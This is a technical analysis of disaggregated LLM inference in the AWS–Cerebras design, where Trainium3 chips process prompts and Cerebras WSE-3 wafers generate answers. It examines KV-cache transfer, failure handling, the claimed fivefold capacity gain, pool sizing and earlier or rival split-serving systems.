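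The wafers can't keep many caches in SRAM while they wait for users to reply or programs to finish. The memory servers of the four CS-3 systems could hold the caches of about 2,200 conversations of this length and return one to the wafers in about 0.02 seconds. Another option is a store shared by all machines. sysdesign-wiki describes how Cloudflare keeps caches for the model Kimi K2.5 on solid-state drives, where any prefill machine can find the cache from an earlier request. Trainium3 and the WSE-3 could share such a store only if they used the same cache format.

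Some services remove a model's private reasoning from the history before the next turn. The history then no longer matches the stored cache, so Trainium3 has to process the rest of the answer again. The router also has to send each conversation back to the machines that hold its cache, even when others are less busy.

AI agents make this harder because they take many short turns with a long history. At the AgentX benchmark's median of 142,000 input and 444 output tokens, the example model's cache takes up 23 GB at 8 bits. Sending all of it takes 0.47 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. Writing 444 tokens takes about 0.3 seconds at 1,500 tokens per second, roughly the fastest the WSE-3 could run with a text that long. Sending the whole cache every turn would therefore take longer than writing the answer, and would add 47 seconds over 100 turns.

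If 97% of the text is old and the Cerebras side has kept the cache for it, Trainium3 needs to send only 0.7 GB, which takes 0.014 seconds. The memory servers can load the rest in about 0.04 seconds. The split service therefore suits agents well only if the old caches stay near the wafers, instead of being transferred in full at every turn.

### When one side fails

Splitting a request between machines gives it more ways to fail. In the abstract for her November 2026 talk at QCon SF, a software conference, Cerebras's inference engineering lead Nancy Zheng lists handling failures without disrupting answers in progress among the main challenges. Cerebras's complete software package monitors the health of its machines. AWS and Cerebras haven't published a recovery procedure for the Bedrock service, but its design suggests the effects of each failure.

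If a Trainium3 server fails during prefill, the router can send the prompt to another one. The user waits a fraction of a second longer, because the answer hasn't started yet. If the server fails during the transfer, the wafers have to discard the incomplete cache. Answers that the WSE-3 has already started continue, because decode no longer needs Trainium3. If all the prefill servers were down, the CS-3 systems could in principle process prompts themselves, but that would leave less capacity for generating answers.

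Losing a wafer is worse. Each of the four wafers holds 20 of the model's 80 layers, so one failure stops every answer on all four and erases the part of the caches in that wafer's SRAM. The text generated so far isn't lost, because the router has already passed the tokens on to the user. The router can add each answer's tokens to its original prompt and send both through prefill again, so another group of wafers can continue the answer.

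Suppose a wafer fails after generating 600 tokens. If Trainium3 has kept the prompt's cache, it needs about a hundredth of a second to process those 600 tokens and 0.21 seconds to send the cache at 400 gigabits per second. If it has deleted the cache, the pause lasts about half a second. Either way, the user might hardly notice if another group of wafers is free. But keeping spare groups is expensive when four CS-3 systems serve as few as three users.

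### What Nitro isolates

Trainium3 computes the KV cache from the prompt, so the cache needs as much protection as the prompt. Amazon promised that the CS-3 systems and Trainium servers would operate with "the same security, isolation, and operational consistency" that customers expect from AWS. For this, Amazon relies on the Nitro System, which includes cards that take over networking, storage, security and virtualization from a server's main processor. Nitro enforces the boundaries between customers' private networks, and EFA traffic can't cross between them.

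Nitro can control what enters and leaves a Cerebras system, but it can't monitor what happens inside the wafer. The WSE-3 may hold several customers' caches in the same SRAM while it generates their answers. The software that places the caches and Cerebras's decode engine have to keep them apart. Any service that batches different customers' requests on one chip, including Trainium3, relies on software in the same way. AWS wrote that software for Trainium3, but on the wafer it depends on Cerebras's.

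## What the fivefold figure measures and when it holds

In March 2026 Cerebras promised AWS customers "5x more high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint". This figure describes how many fast tokens the system can deliver to all its users together. SiliconANGLE reported it as a fivefold gain in "the speed at which AI models generate output", but it does not describe how quickly each answer appears.

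The joint press release that Amazon published claims "dramatically higher capacity for fast output tokens" but gives no fivefold figure. Cerebras has since repeated the number with different units. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* gave it as five times the tokens per second per watt of "existing solutions", with AMD's hardware handling the prompts. In November, the abstract of Nancy Zheng's talk at QCon SF gave the figure as "up to 5x higher throughput", and Talpade reported five times the tokens per megawatt. Capacity per CS-3, per watt and per unit of floor space can differ a lot when the system includes a second kind of machine.

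### Why each answer doesn't appear five times as fast

After prefill, every output token of the 70-billion-weight example passes through 80 layers on the same four wafers, whichever chip processed the prompt. A user who gets 2,000 tokens per second from CS-3 systems alone will therefore get about 2,000 from the split service. A fivefold increase would mean 10,000 tokens per second, about three times the ceiling calculated for four wafers after 32,000 tokens of text. The large gain in speed over GPUs comes from the wafer, so a customer can get it without any Trainium chips.

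The split does remove pauses. If the wafers process prompts at half their peak rate, the same share assumed for Trainium3, the example's 32,000-token prompt occupies all four wafers for 0.19 seconds. If decode stops during that time, every other answer falls about 370 tokens behind. With a constant stream of new prompts, these pauses could cut each user's average speed to a fifth, and the split would restore it. SiliconANGLE's wording would be right only in that case. But an operator that sells speed would admit fewer users to prevent this. Cerebras seems to do so, since Talpade reports that generation speed stayed the same when the company moved prefill off its wafers.

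On GPUs, an operator can turn spare capacity into speed by serving fewer people at once. This adds little speed on the wafers because different users' tokens are in different layers and hardly delay each other, so the extra capacity goes to serving more users.

### Reconstructing the figure

Neither company has published a derivation, so what follows is a reconstruction. If a CS-3 that does both jobs spends a share *p* of its time on prompts, it has 1 − *p* left for answers. Moving prefill elsewhere lets it spend all its time on answers, so its capacity grows by a factor of

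1 / (1 − *p*).

A fivefold gain requires *p* = 80%. The gain is sensitive to this share, falling to twofold at 50% and rising to tenfold at 90%.

The share depends on the number of prompt tokens per output token (*r*) and on how many times faster the wafers process prompt tokens than they generate output tokens, counting all users together (*k*). The gain is 1 + *r*/*k*.

If *k* = 8, eight prompt tokens take as much wafer time as one output token. With 32 prompt tokens per output token, the wafers spend four units of time on prefill for every unit on output. Removing prefill cuts the total from five units to one, so capacity grows fivefold. With only four prompt tokens per output token, prefill takes half a unit, and removing it multiplies capacity by 1.5.

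The running example has 32 prompt tokens per output token. Whether *k* is near eight depends mostly on how many users fit on the wafers. At half their peak rate, the four wafers process about 172,000 prompt tokens per second. The table compares that rate with decode at 2,000 tokens per second per user.

| Weights and caches | Users at once | Output tokens per second, all users | Prefill speed relative to decode (*k*) | Gain from removing prefill |
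|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 16-bit | 3 | 6,000 | 29 | 2.1 |
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit caches | 10 | 20,000 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| Both 8-bit | 20 | 40,000 | 4.3 | 8.5 |

A factor of about five is therefore realistic for this model if around ten users fit at once. With three, the gain is smaller, because the wafers work on so few answers at once that prompts take up only about half their time. The gain might be smaller still, because the formula assumes that the wafers do one job at a time, but with three users most layers are idle at any moment and could process prompt tokens between output tokens.

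The press release says that decode "typically represents the majority of inference time". This can be true of the time a user waits even when prefill takes 80% of the machines' time. In the ten-user case, a user spends 0.19 seconds waiting for prefill and 0.5 seconds receiving the answer, so decode takes 73% of that user's time. But ten users share the wafers during decode, so each answer uses only 0.05 seconds of machine time for decode, and prefill takes 79% of the machine time.

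### What the "hardware footprint" has to include

Cerebras didn't define "footprint", and the reconstruction so far counts only the CS-3 systems, not the Trainium3 chips that take over prefill. If the wafers deliver five times as many answers, five times as many prompts need processing. Prefill used to take 80% of the wafers' time, so the Trainium3 chips have to do four times as much prefill as the wafers could if they did nothing else.

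In the ten-user case, that takes about 93 Trainium3 chips running at half their peak rate, alongside four CS-3 systems. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.05 an hour per chip, the Trainium3 chips would cost AWS about $98 an hour. Xie and colleagues price the parts of each CS-3 at $450,000, which comes to about $41 an hour for all four systems over five years. By these figures, the combined system would deliver 4.7 times the tokens of the four CS-3s alone for 3.4 times the money, or 1.4 times as many tokens per dollar. This understates the gain, because the Trainium3 figure covers the full cost of ownership while the Cerebras figure leaves out power, buildings and Cerebras's profit. Even so, the gain per dollar must be well below fivefold.

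The same reasoning works for floor space or power. Let *x* be the prefill work per unit of decode work (*r*/*k* in the formula above), and let *s* be how many times more prefill Trainium3 can do than a CS-3 in the same footprint. Counting all the hardware, the gain is

(1 + *x*) / (1 + *x*/*s*).

| Trainium3's prefill rate per unit of footprint, relative to the CS-3 | Gain if prefill took 80% of the wafers' time |
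|---|---|
| Same | 1.0 |
| 5 times | 2.8 |
| 10 times | 3.6 |
| 20 times | 4.2 |

If Trainium3 needed as much space as a CS-3 for the same prefill work, the split would gain nothing. However long the prompts are, the gain can't exceed *s*, the number of times more compact the prefill hardware is than a CS-3. A fivefold gain for the whole installation therefore requires *s* to be greater than five. If *s* were ten, prefill would have to take 89% of the wafers' time before the split, compared with 80% if the space for the prefill hardware isn't counted.

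Trainium3 might meet that condition. An UltraServer with 144 chips has the dense 8-bit compute of about 23 CS-3 systems. According to Xie and colleagues, a rack holds two CS-3 wafers, so those systems would fill 12 racks. If footprint is measured by floor space, a fivefold gain is possible only if the UltraServer fits into less than 2.4 racks, a fifth of that space. The claim is much easier to meet if "the same hardware footprint" means the same number of CS-3 systems.

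### Prefix caching and larger batches

Prefix caching weakens the case for the split because most of an agent's prompt is text that earlier requests already included. AgentX's median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, or 320 input tokens per output token. Without caching, the wafers would have to process all of that text each time and would spend nearly all their time on prefill.

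The next table uses the example model with 8-bit weights and caches. Four wafers have room for four users at once with prompts this long. If each user gets 1,500 tokens per second, a 444-token answer uses 0.074 seconds of the wafers' time.

| Share of the prompt already in the cache | Wafer time for prefill | Prefill's share of the wafers' time | Gain from removing prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 s | 95% | 21 |
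| 85% | 0.33 s | 82% | 5.5 |
| 97% | 0.07 s | 48% | 1.9 |

The two cached cases are the ends of the range in the study of agent and long-text workloads that Anwar and Keshvadi cite. The gain in these cases ranges from less than twofold to slightly above fivefold. Without a stated cache rate, a fivefold figure is therefore a poor guide to the gain for coding agents, the service's main customers. Xie and colleagues observe that caching has already reduced the computation agents need for prefill, but not for decode.

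Longer answers have the same effect. Both companies promote the service by noting that reasoning models and coding agents generate many more tokens per request. That is a good argument for a faster decode chip, but it weakens the case for moving prefill off it. If the answer in the running example were 15 times as long and nothing else changed, *r* would fall from 32 to about 2, and with *k* = 8 the gain would be less than 1.3.

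The split can also free memory on the wafers, which would let them serve more users. While a CS-3 processes a prompt, it has to store the numbers passing between layers, which take up about 0.5 GB for all 32,000 tokens of the example at 16 bits. The 10.5 GB cache matters more, because it occupies memory on the wafers before the answer has begun. If a system has room for three caches and one always belongs to an unfinished prompt, it can generate only two answers at once.

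Getting that place back would raise the gain from 2.1 to 2.6 with three places, but only from 4.7 to 4.8 with ten, so freed memory alone can't explain a fivefold gain in this example. The wafers would lose the benefit if they reserved memory for each cache while Trainium3 was still computing it.

### The production test of 14 November 2026

The best evidence for the fivefold figure comes from Cerebras's cloud, where AMD Instinct GPUs began handling prefill for GPT-OSS-120B. Talpade's chart shows a shared endpoint's throughput per megawatt over about four hours on 14 November, before and after Cerebras switched to disaggregated inference. Throughput rose to five times its earlier level, "with no loss in token generation speed".

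Since the endpoint served real customers, the test included the uneven prompt lengths and arrival times that a simulation might miss. But it compared two periods on one afternoon without controlling for changes in traffic, and throughput on a live service depends partly on demand. Demand is unlikely to have grown fivefold within minutes, so Cerebras may have served similar traffic with far fewer CS-3 systems, or it may have had a backlog. Talpade doesn't say which, and doesn't give the number of machines, the lengths of the prompts and answers, or the share of text already in the cache.

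According to Talpade, "this combination" of GPUs and CS-3 systems delivered five times the throughput per megawatt of "a CS-3-only configuration". This wording suggests that Cerebras counted the GPUs' power, but the post doesn't state which equipment the megawatts cover. Leaving out the GPUs would make the fivefold result much easier to reach.

Whether a fivefold gain is plausible with GPU power included depends on how efficiently the GPUs calculate. At 23 kilowatts, a CS-3 has 0.68 petaflops of dense compute per kilowatt. By the formula for total footprint, the GPUs would need more than five times that, or about 3.4 petaflops per kilowatt, if both machines used the same share of their peak compute. Talpade doesn't name the GPU model, but *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026), a modeling study of future inference hardware, estimates 1,800 watts for Nvidia's Rubin. That is 9.7 petaflops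 per kilowatt at 8 bits, 14 times the CS-3's figure. The comparison favors Rubin because its power figure covers only the GPU package, whereas the CS-3's covers a whole system. Still, the gap is large enough that the fivefold gain could be real with all the power counted.

If the GPUs are as efficient as Rubin, prefill must have taken about 86% of the wafers' time before the switch for tokens per megawatt to rise fivefold. Each kilowatt of CS-3 power would then need about 0.43 kilowatts of GPU power, and each CS-3 would deliver roughly seven times as many tokens as before. If Cerebras left the GPUs' power out of its fivefold figure, each CS-3 would deliver only five times as many.

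The test shows that a CS-3 can take over requests from another company's chip on live traffic without generating tokens more slowly, and that processing prompts can take up enough of the wafers' time to make a large gain possible. Both findings should hold for Bedrock if AWS uses the same CS-3 hardware.

The test can't show how efficiently Trainium3 handles prefill or whether EFA moves the caches fast enough. It also doesn't cover Amazon's Nova models or the trillion-weight models that many coding agents use. Cerebras promised AWS customers a gain per hardware footprint but measured a gain per megawatt. AWS lists two of OpenAI's open-weight models for its own software that splits inference between Trainium chips, so a similar test with Trainium3 should be possible.

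### Sizing the two pools

A split system works at full capacity only when the prefill machines finish prompts as fast as the decode machines can take them. Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Buzz*, a study from Nvidia, give a procedure for finding the right ratio:

1. Among the prefill setups that meet the limit on time to first token, choose the one that processes the most requests per second per GPU.
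2. For each decode setup, divide its output tokens per second per GPU by the length of the answer, minus one because prefill has already produced the first token. This gives requests per second.
3. Choose the number of GPUs in each pool so that the two request rates match, allowing a small tolerance because GPUs come in whole numbers.
4. Divide the total output by the GPUs in both pools, and compare the results at each generation speed.

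If a decode GPU can handle twice as many requests per second as a prefill GPU, the system needs two prefill GPUs for every decode GPU. The pseudocode in the study's appendix seems to invert this ratio, since it would add prefill GPUs when prefill gets faster. Step 2 would also differ slightly on AWS's Trainium-only software, which discards the first token from prefill, so the decode machines have to generate the whole answer.

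In the running example with ten users, the four wafers can take 20 requests per second. A group of sixteen Trainium3 chips processes a 32,000-token prompt in 0.29 seconds, or about 3.5 prompts per second, so AWS would need six of these groups, or 96 chips, to keep up with the wafers. The next table shows what happens to this system when the requests change.

| Requests | Rate the four wafers can take | Rate the 96 Trainium3 chips can supply | Idle capacity |
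|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-token prompt, 1,000-token answer | 20 per second | 21 per second | Almost none |
| Answers four times as long | about 5 per second | 21 per second | About three quarters of Trainium3 |
| Answers a quarter as long | 80 per second | 21 per second | About three quarters of the wafers |
| 97% of each prompt already in the cache | 20 per second | about 565 per second | 96% of Trainium3 |

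A drop in the share of text that is cached can also leave the wafers partly idle. For the AgentX request, four wafers need about 23 Trainium3 chips to keep them busy if 97% of the text is in the cache, but 111 if only 85% is. If AWS planned for 97% and the share fell to 85%, for example because the chips ran out of memory to keep old caches, the wafers would receive only a fifth of the requests they could handle.

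Even a perfectly balanced system needs spare capacity because requests arrive in bursts. In the table's first row, Trainium3 has a margin of only about 4%, so a short rush of prompts would create a queue. Hadidi points out that separate pools add queues and that the weaker pool limits the whole system. The model therefore calculates both maximum throughput and "goodput", the highest request rate at which the system still meets its targets for time to first token and generation speed. For goodput, the time to first token includes the waits in both queues and is taken at the 99th percentile.

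Small deployments are harder to balance. In the example, AWS can add CS-3 systems only in fours and Trainium3 chips only in groups of 16, unless it divides the model differently. Adding or removing one group of Trainium3 chips changes the supply of prompts by a sixth when there are four wafers, but would change it by less than 2% if there were 40.

Xie and colleagues consider the fixed ratio a serious weakness of pairing different chips. An operator with only GPUs can move them from prefill to decode when usage changes, but a company that buys two kinds of hardware fixes the ratio when it orders them. They note that reasoning models first made decode more demanding, and that caching then made prefill less demanding for agents. One ratio is unlikely to suit the five years or more that the machines will be in service. Zheng's design questions for mixed hardware include what ratio of GPUs to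 Cerebras systems to use and how to keep capacity interchangeable as load shifts.

AWS is in a better position than most buyers because Trainium3 can run both stages, so AWS could use spare chips for its cheaper Trainium-only service. Having too few Trainium3 chips would cost more than having too many, because the CS-3 systems have fewer other uses. The CS-3 systems could process some prompts themselves, but that would use up part of the capacity the split was supposed to add.

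In Hadidi's simulations, when an operator committed to hardware early and models or conditions then changed, the median loss was 36% of goodput compared with what a better choice could have achieved. Changing the pool sizes and how the model was divided among the same machines cut the loss to 9%. The main comparison based its SRAM chip on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX and didn't include the WSE-3, so the percentages don't apply directly to the AWS system. But they suggest that AWS should avoid permanently tying a fixed number of Trainium3 chips to each CS-3.

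### When separation pays

Mitra and colleagues simulated hundreds of thousands of designs to find when the split is worthwhile. They modeled Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at 4-bit precision, running DeepSeek-R1 and Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. For each generation speed, they compared the best split system with the best shared one. The shared systems could use chunked prefill, which made them a stronger baseline.

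The split helped most when prompts were much longer than answers and the model had more than about 10 billion weights. It helped little with small models or long answers. The reconstruction of Cerebras's figure also gives a larger gain for long prompts, but for a different reason. Nvidia's gain came from dividing the model differently for each stage, not from matching the chip to the job, because both pools used the same GPUs. Model size mattered because a large model spreads over more GPUs and can be divided in more ways.

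The split helped most at medium generation speeds, where the decode GPUs could be set up for faster answers without slowing prefill. The best ratio of prefill to decode GPUs also changed with speed. For DeepSeek-R1, 3.5 prefill GPUs per decode GPU worked well when users accepted slow answers, but performance fell as the required speed rose. A ratio of 0.5 worked well for fast answers and badly for slow ones. A system with one fixed ratio would therefore suit only part of the market, even if everyone's prompts had the same length.

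Mitra and colleagues assumed in their simulations that there were enough requests to keep both pools busy and that each layer's transfer fully overlapped with the computation of the next. They left the reuse of old caches for later work. That omission matters most for coding agents, whose prompts are very long but contain little new text. A scheduler that applied the study's rule to the full prompt length would send the split system many requests that gain little from it.

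Cerebras recommended the split for "large, stable workloads" and said that most customers have a more varied mix, which implies that most shouldn't expect five times the capacity on all their work. Bedrock could make traffic steadier by combining many customers' requests for the same model, as Cerebras did on its GPT-OSS-120B endpoint. Thousands of small, irregular workloads can add up to a large and fairly stable one, unless they all change together, for instance when a popular coding tool starts sending longer prompts.

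Since AWS and Cerebras plan to offer both modes, the router could in principle choose between them for each request. For the example model, processing 32,000 new tokens would occupy four wafers for 0.19 seconds, so Trainium3 should handle them. The wafers could process a short follow-up question themselves if they still held the earlier cache.

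## Earlier and rival split designs, and whether AWS's was a first

The French trade publication LeMagIT reportedly judged in March 2026 that the AWS and Cerebras design was unprecedented for a cloud provider. Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium* went further, saying the companies were collaborating "in a way that redefines the nature of these workloads". Whether these judgments hold depends on which part of the design is supposed to be new: running prefill and decode on separate machines, using a different kind of chip for each stage, combining chips from two vendors, or selling the result as a public cloud service.

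### Where the method came from

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington released *Splitwise* in November 2023, more than two years before the AWS announcement. Their system has one pool of machines for prefill and another for decode, plus a mixed pool that does either job when demand shifts. For long prompts, it sends the KV cache layer by layer while prefill is still running.

Splitwise also included designs that mix different chips. In one, Nvidia's H100 GPUs process the prompts and the older A100s generate the answers. The H100 calculates about three times as fast as the A100 but reads its memory only about 1.6 times as fast, so an operator gives up relatively little by generating answers on the older chip. In simulations based on traffic from Microsoft's cloud, the best split clusters delivered up to 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost, or up to 2.35 times for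 the same cost and power.

Splitwise aimed to save money at ordinary speeds. It gave decode to the cheaper chip, because decode would have left most of an expensive chip's computing power unused. AWS and Cerebras instead give decode to the more expensive chip, which has over 4,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Trainium3, because the Bedrock service is meant to offer speeds that ordinary chips can't reach.

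*DistServe* (2024), from Peking University and the University of California, San Diego, focused on response times. As GeekRadar notes, it showed that separating the stages helps a service meet its targets for both the first token and the tokens after it. DistServe sets the number of GPUs and the division of the model separately for each stage. If the connections between servers are slow, it puts matching prefill and decode GPUs in the same server, so the cache never leaves it. Compared with the best systems of the time, DistServe handled up to 7.4 times as many requests, or met targets up to 12.6 times as strict, while keeping more than 90% of requests within the targets.

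Moonshot AI described *Mooncake* in mid-2024 as the system behind its chatbot Kimi, so the split was already serving the public by then. Mooncake separates the two stages and keeps old caches in a shared store built from the GPU servers' underused ordinary memory and solid-state drives. Its scheduler considers where a prompt's cache is stored as well as how busy each machine is. Throughput rose by up to 525% in some simulated long-text cases, but Kimi handled 75% more requests on real traffic, so an "up to" figure for split inference can be far higher than the gain in actual use.

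The method has since become a standard option in software for serving models. AWS added it to its Trainium software in mid-2025, and Nvidia supports it in Dynamo, its open-source program for coordinating inference across many machines. In the abstract for QCon San Francisco's *Inside the Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference* (2026), Cerebras says the largest AI providers now run each stage on the hardware best suited to it. Cerebras is describing its own market, and the abstract gives no count of providers or share of traffic.

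### Chips from two vendors

Nvidia planned a single-vendor split design before AWS announced its own. In September 2025, Nvidia introduced the Rubin CPX, a specialized prefill chip with cheaper, slower memory than its main GPUs. Nvidia later canceled the chip, according to *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference* (Shilov, 2026).

In October 2025, the startup EXO Labs gave a small demonstration that came closer to the AWS design. It ran prefill on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, and decode on an Apple Mac Studio. The Nvidia machine calculates faster, but the Mac has three times the memory bandwidth. Running Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 32 tokens, the pair finished 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Nvidia machine alone. Such a short answer favors the split over the Mac alone, because the Mac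 spends most of its time on prefill.

EXO's test also shows that systems without wafer-scale chips can have the same network problem. The cache for that prompt is about 1.07 GB at 16 bits, which takes 0.86 seconds to send over the 10-gigabit link EXO used. Sending it after prefill would have added more than a third to the total time of 2.3 seconds. EXO sent each layer's cache as soon as it was ready, so the transfer could fit within the 1.5 seconds of prefill.

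*Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving on Multi-Vendor GPUs* (2025) addresses the same arrangement for data centers. It describes two difficulties that AWS and Cerebras share. GPUs from different vendors store the cache in incompatible ways, so a module converts the data during transfer. The operator also has to decide how to divide the model on each side and how many machines each side needs. These choices affect each other, so the system searches for them together.

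Cerebras's KV Portal does the job of that conversion module for the WSE-3, and balancing the pools is as much a problem for Trainium3 and wafers as for two brands of GPU. The wafer adds difficulties of its own, because its software has to spread each layer's part of a cache over tens of thousands of cores, and its SRAM is so small that a cache arriving early takes up space another user could be using. GPUs with hundreds of gigabytes per chip usually have room to hold a cache until it is needed.

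### Cerebras's other partners

Cerebras announced three more pairings between July and December 2026. In each, a partner's hardware processes the prompts (prefill) and the WSE-3 or a successor generates the answers. The pairings differ mainly in the prefill hardware, the network and how far along they are.

| Partner | Announced in 2026 | Prefill hardware | How the cache travels | Status in early December 2026 |
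|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 13 March | Trainium3 | EFA | Bedrock launch expected in the first quarter of 2027, as of August |
| AMD | 23 July | Helios racks of Instinct GPUs | RDMA, through KV Portal | Instinct GPUs working in Cerebras's cloud by 14 November |
| Gimlet Labs | 12 October | GPUs | Not disclosed | Private deployments running |
| Nvidia | 1 December | GB300 NVL72 racks | RDMA over Ethernet, through KV Portal | First customer deployments begun, Cerebras's cloud due by the end of the year |

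When AMD and Cerebras announced their plan, they had not disclosed prices, supported models or results from a complete system, according to eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips*. Shilov adds that they hadn't said how the machines would connect. Their promise of up to five times as many tokens per second per watt was based on modeling. According to a footnote in AMD's press release (2026), they compared a Helios rack and wafers with wafers alone, running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 at a similar speed per user.

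The November production result was also fivefold, but it doesn't confirm the July estimate. Cerebras measured it on the much smaller GPT-OSS-120B, and Talpade mentions AMD Instinct GPUs without saying whether they were in Helios racks. Prompt lengths, cache reuse and the number of users on the wafers probably differed too, so the two figures could easily have been very different.

**Gimlet Labs**, a San Francisco company, makes software that runs different parts of a model on different makers' chips. The AWS, AMD and Nvidia pairings each tie Cerebras's wafers to one supplier's prefill hardware, while Gimlet's business depends on mixing suppliers. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the companies had already worked with customers for several quarters and were serving tokens in private deployments by October, so some of this joint work may be older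 than the AWS announcement.

Gimlet aims for up to 3,000 tokens per second and plans 100 megawatts of Cerebras-powered capacity. If all that power went to CS-3 systems at 23 kilowatts each, it would run about 4,300 of them, with parts costing close to $2 billion by SemiAnalysis's estimate. The speed target is also ambitious, since the calculated ceiling on four CS-3 wafers was 3,300 tokens per second for the 70-billion-weight example after 32,000 tokens of text. Gimlet will also offer the faster CS-4, which makes the target more realistic.

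**Nvidia.** The agreement of 1 December is the most surprising of the four because Nvidia and Cerebras "once pitched rival answers to AI computing" (Peddie, 2026, *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*). Dynamo assigns each request to machines on both sides and schedules the work. The roadmap for 2027 adds Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and the CS-4 and CS-5. The companies are also exploring NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips join Nvidia's fast GPU network.

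At half its peak 8-bit rate, one GB300 rack could process about 31 of the example's 32,000-token prompts per second. In the ten-user case, four CS-3 systems take 20 per second, so one rack could keep about six busy. The larger Trainium3 UltraServer has the same 8-bit peak and could supply about as many. With the model's weights at 4 bits, the Nvidia rack could supply more, about twelve if attention stayed at 8 bits.

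Nvidia says operators can move its GPUs between prefill for the wafers and other work as demand changes. This eases the problem of a fixed hardware ratio, but only on the prefill side, just as spare Trainium3 chips could serve AWS customers who pay lower prices. Nvidia promises more throughput per megawatt but gives no figure, and GeekRadar found no result for the GB300 and CS-3 comparable to Cerebras's test with AMD.

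AMD and Nvidia both present Cerebras's wafers as an addition for the top of the market. Nvidia's announcement describes the combination as serving "the premium range", and AMD keeps Helios as its foundation for high-volume work. Cerebras gains access to their customers, but both companies can keep selling their own complete inference systems. So can AWS, especially because it unveiled its own decode chip, the Trainium3SR, on the day of the Nvidia deal (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*).

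### Nvidia's Groq chips and splits inside decode

Nvidia has another source of fast decode hardware. TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* reports that Nvidia licensed technology from the chip startup Groq for $20 billion. Groq's chips, like the WSE-3, keep a model's weights in SRAM. Nvidia now sells a version as the Groq 3 LPX, so it can supply both the prefill and decode hardware for a split system. Cerebras, a competitor, called the deal an acquisition and linked it to the same trend as its own agreement with AWS.

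The Groq pairing probably splits the work differently from AWS's design. In every layer of a language model, attention reads the KV cache, and then a feed-forward part multiplies the token's numbers by large blocks of weights, using no data from other tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are in the feed-forward part. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the two parts alternate through every layer and that each reads its own memory. An operator can therefore keep attention and the caches on GPUs with plenty of HBM and put the feed-forward weights on SRAM chips. Hadidi's study *Should You Split Decode?* modeled its SRAM chip on the Groq 3 LPX.

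A split by stage sends the cache across the network once, before the answer begins, while a split between attention and feed-forward sends data across twice per layer for every new token, or 160 times per token in the 80-layer example. Each of those crossings carries only 8,192 numbers, about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each, but the next step can't start until they arrive.

The following table applies both designs to Trainium3 and the WSE-3, with 16-bit weights and caches. It assumes sixteen Trainium3 chips and a delay of 5 microseconds for each crossing, which is SemiAnalysis's figure for the delay between two wafers. About 80% of the weights in a model shaped like Llama 3 70B belong to the feed-forward parts, so three wafers can hold them.

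| | Split by stage | Attention on Trainium3, feed-forward on the WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers needed | 4 | 3 |
| Crossings | Once per request | 160 per output token |
| Data sent for a 1,000-token answer | 10.5 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Where the caches stay during decode | SRAM on the wafers | HBM on Trainium3 |
| Users with 32,000-token prompts that fit | 3 | About 230 |
| Highest speed for one user (tokens/s) | 3,300 | About 700 |

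Splitting each layer sends less data in total and removes the wafer's worst limitation, its lack of room for caches. But the crossings between Trainium3 and the wafers take 0.8 milliseconds per token. Trainium3 takes another 0.44 milliseconds to read the attention weights and the cache, and the wafers take 0.19 milliseconds for the feed-forward calculations. If a faster connection cut each crossing to 1 microsecond, the maximum speed would rise to about 1,260 tokens per second. At 20 microseconds per crossing, the crossings would keep it below 310.

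The 230 users couldn't all get fast answers either. Reading 20 users' caches from the HBM of sixteen chips takes about 2.7 milliseconds per step, so none of those users could receive more than about 370 tokens per second. Keeping the caches in HBM brings back the bandwidth limit that the wafer was supposed to remove. AWS could raise the limit by adding Trainium3 chips, but it would then be buying a large HBM system as well as the wafers.

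Talpade's chart for Cerebras gives a similar ranking by generation speed, placing designs that split each layer between attention and feed-forward above ordinary GPU serving but below a split by stage. The chart also includes a split form of speculative decoding, which runs the drafting model on one machine and the large model on another. Little more than the drafted tokens crosses the network, so bandwidth hardly matters, but each round still waits for a message in both directions. The chart gives no measured speeds, and Cerebras sells hardware for the top-ranked design. The arithmetic supports the ranking for very fast answers, but splitting each layer could be better for a service that wants a few hundred tokens per second for many people with long prompts.

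A split by stage eases the wafer's memory limit only while a prompt is in prefill or its cache is waiting for space on the wafer. Once decode begins, the whole cache has to be on the wafer, and four CS-3 wafers at 16 bits still have room for only three users. Getting past that limit would require keeping attention on the HBM side, storing smaller caches or buying more wafers. This also qualifies SemiAnalysis's prediction about the CS-4, which it expects split systems to pair with HBM-based hardware and so do much to overcome its small memory.

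### Which "first" belongs to AWS

AWS's own claim was narrower than the press judgments. Amazon's press release calls AWS "the first cloud provider for Cerebras's disaggregated inference solution", and the copy Cerebras posted for investors says the same. The claim covers only one supplier's product, so other companies could already have been selling split inference on other hardware. Burke (2026), in *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration*, writes that AWS was also the first hyperscaler, meaning an operator of very large clouds, to host Cerebras hardware. Hosting that hardware doesn't require splitting inference, since the CS-3 can run both stages.

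The next table compares the four possible novelties with the earlier designs and the 2026 pairings.

| What might be new | Earliest public design or announcement | Earliest working system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machines for prefill and decode | Splitwise, November 2023 | Mooncake was serving Kimi's users by mid-2024 |
| A different chip for each stage | Splitwise, with H100s and A100s | EXO's demonstration, October 2025, if not earlier |
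| Chips from two vendors | The multi-vendor GPU system, September 2025 | EXO's demonstration, October 2025, if not earlier |
| Two vendors' chips in a public cloud service | AWS and Cerebras, 13 March 2026 | Cerebras's cloud with AMD GPUs, by 14 November 2026 |

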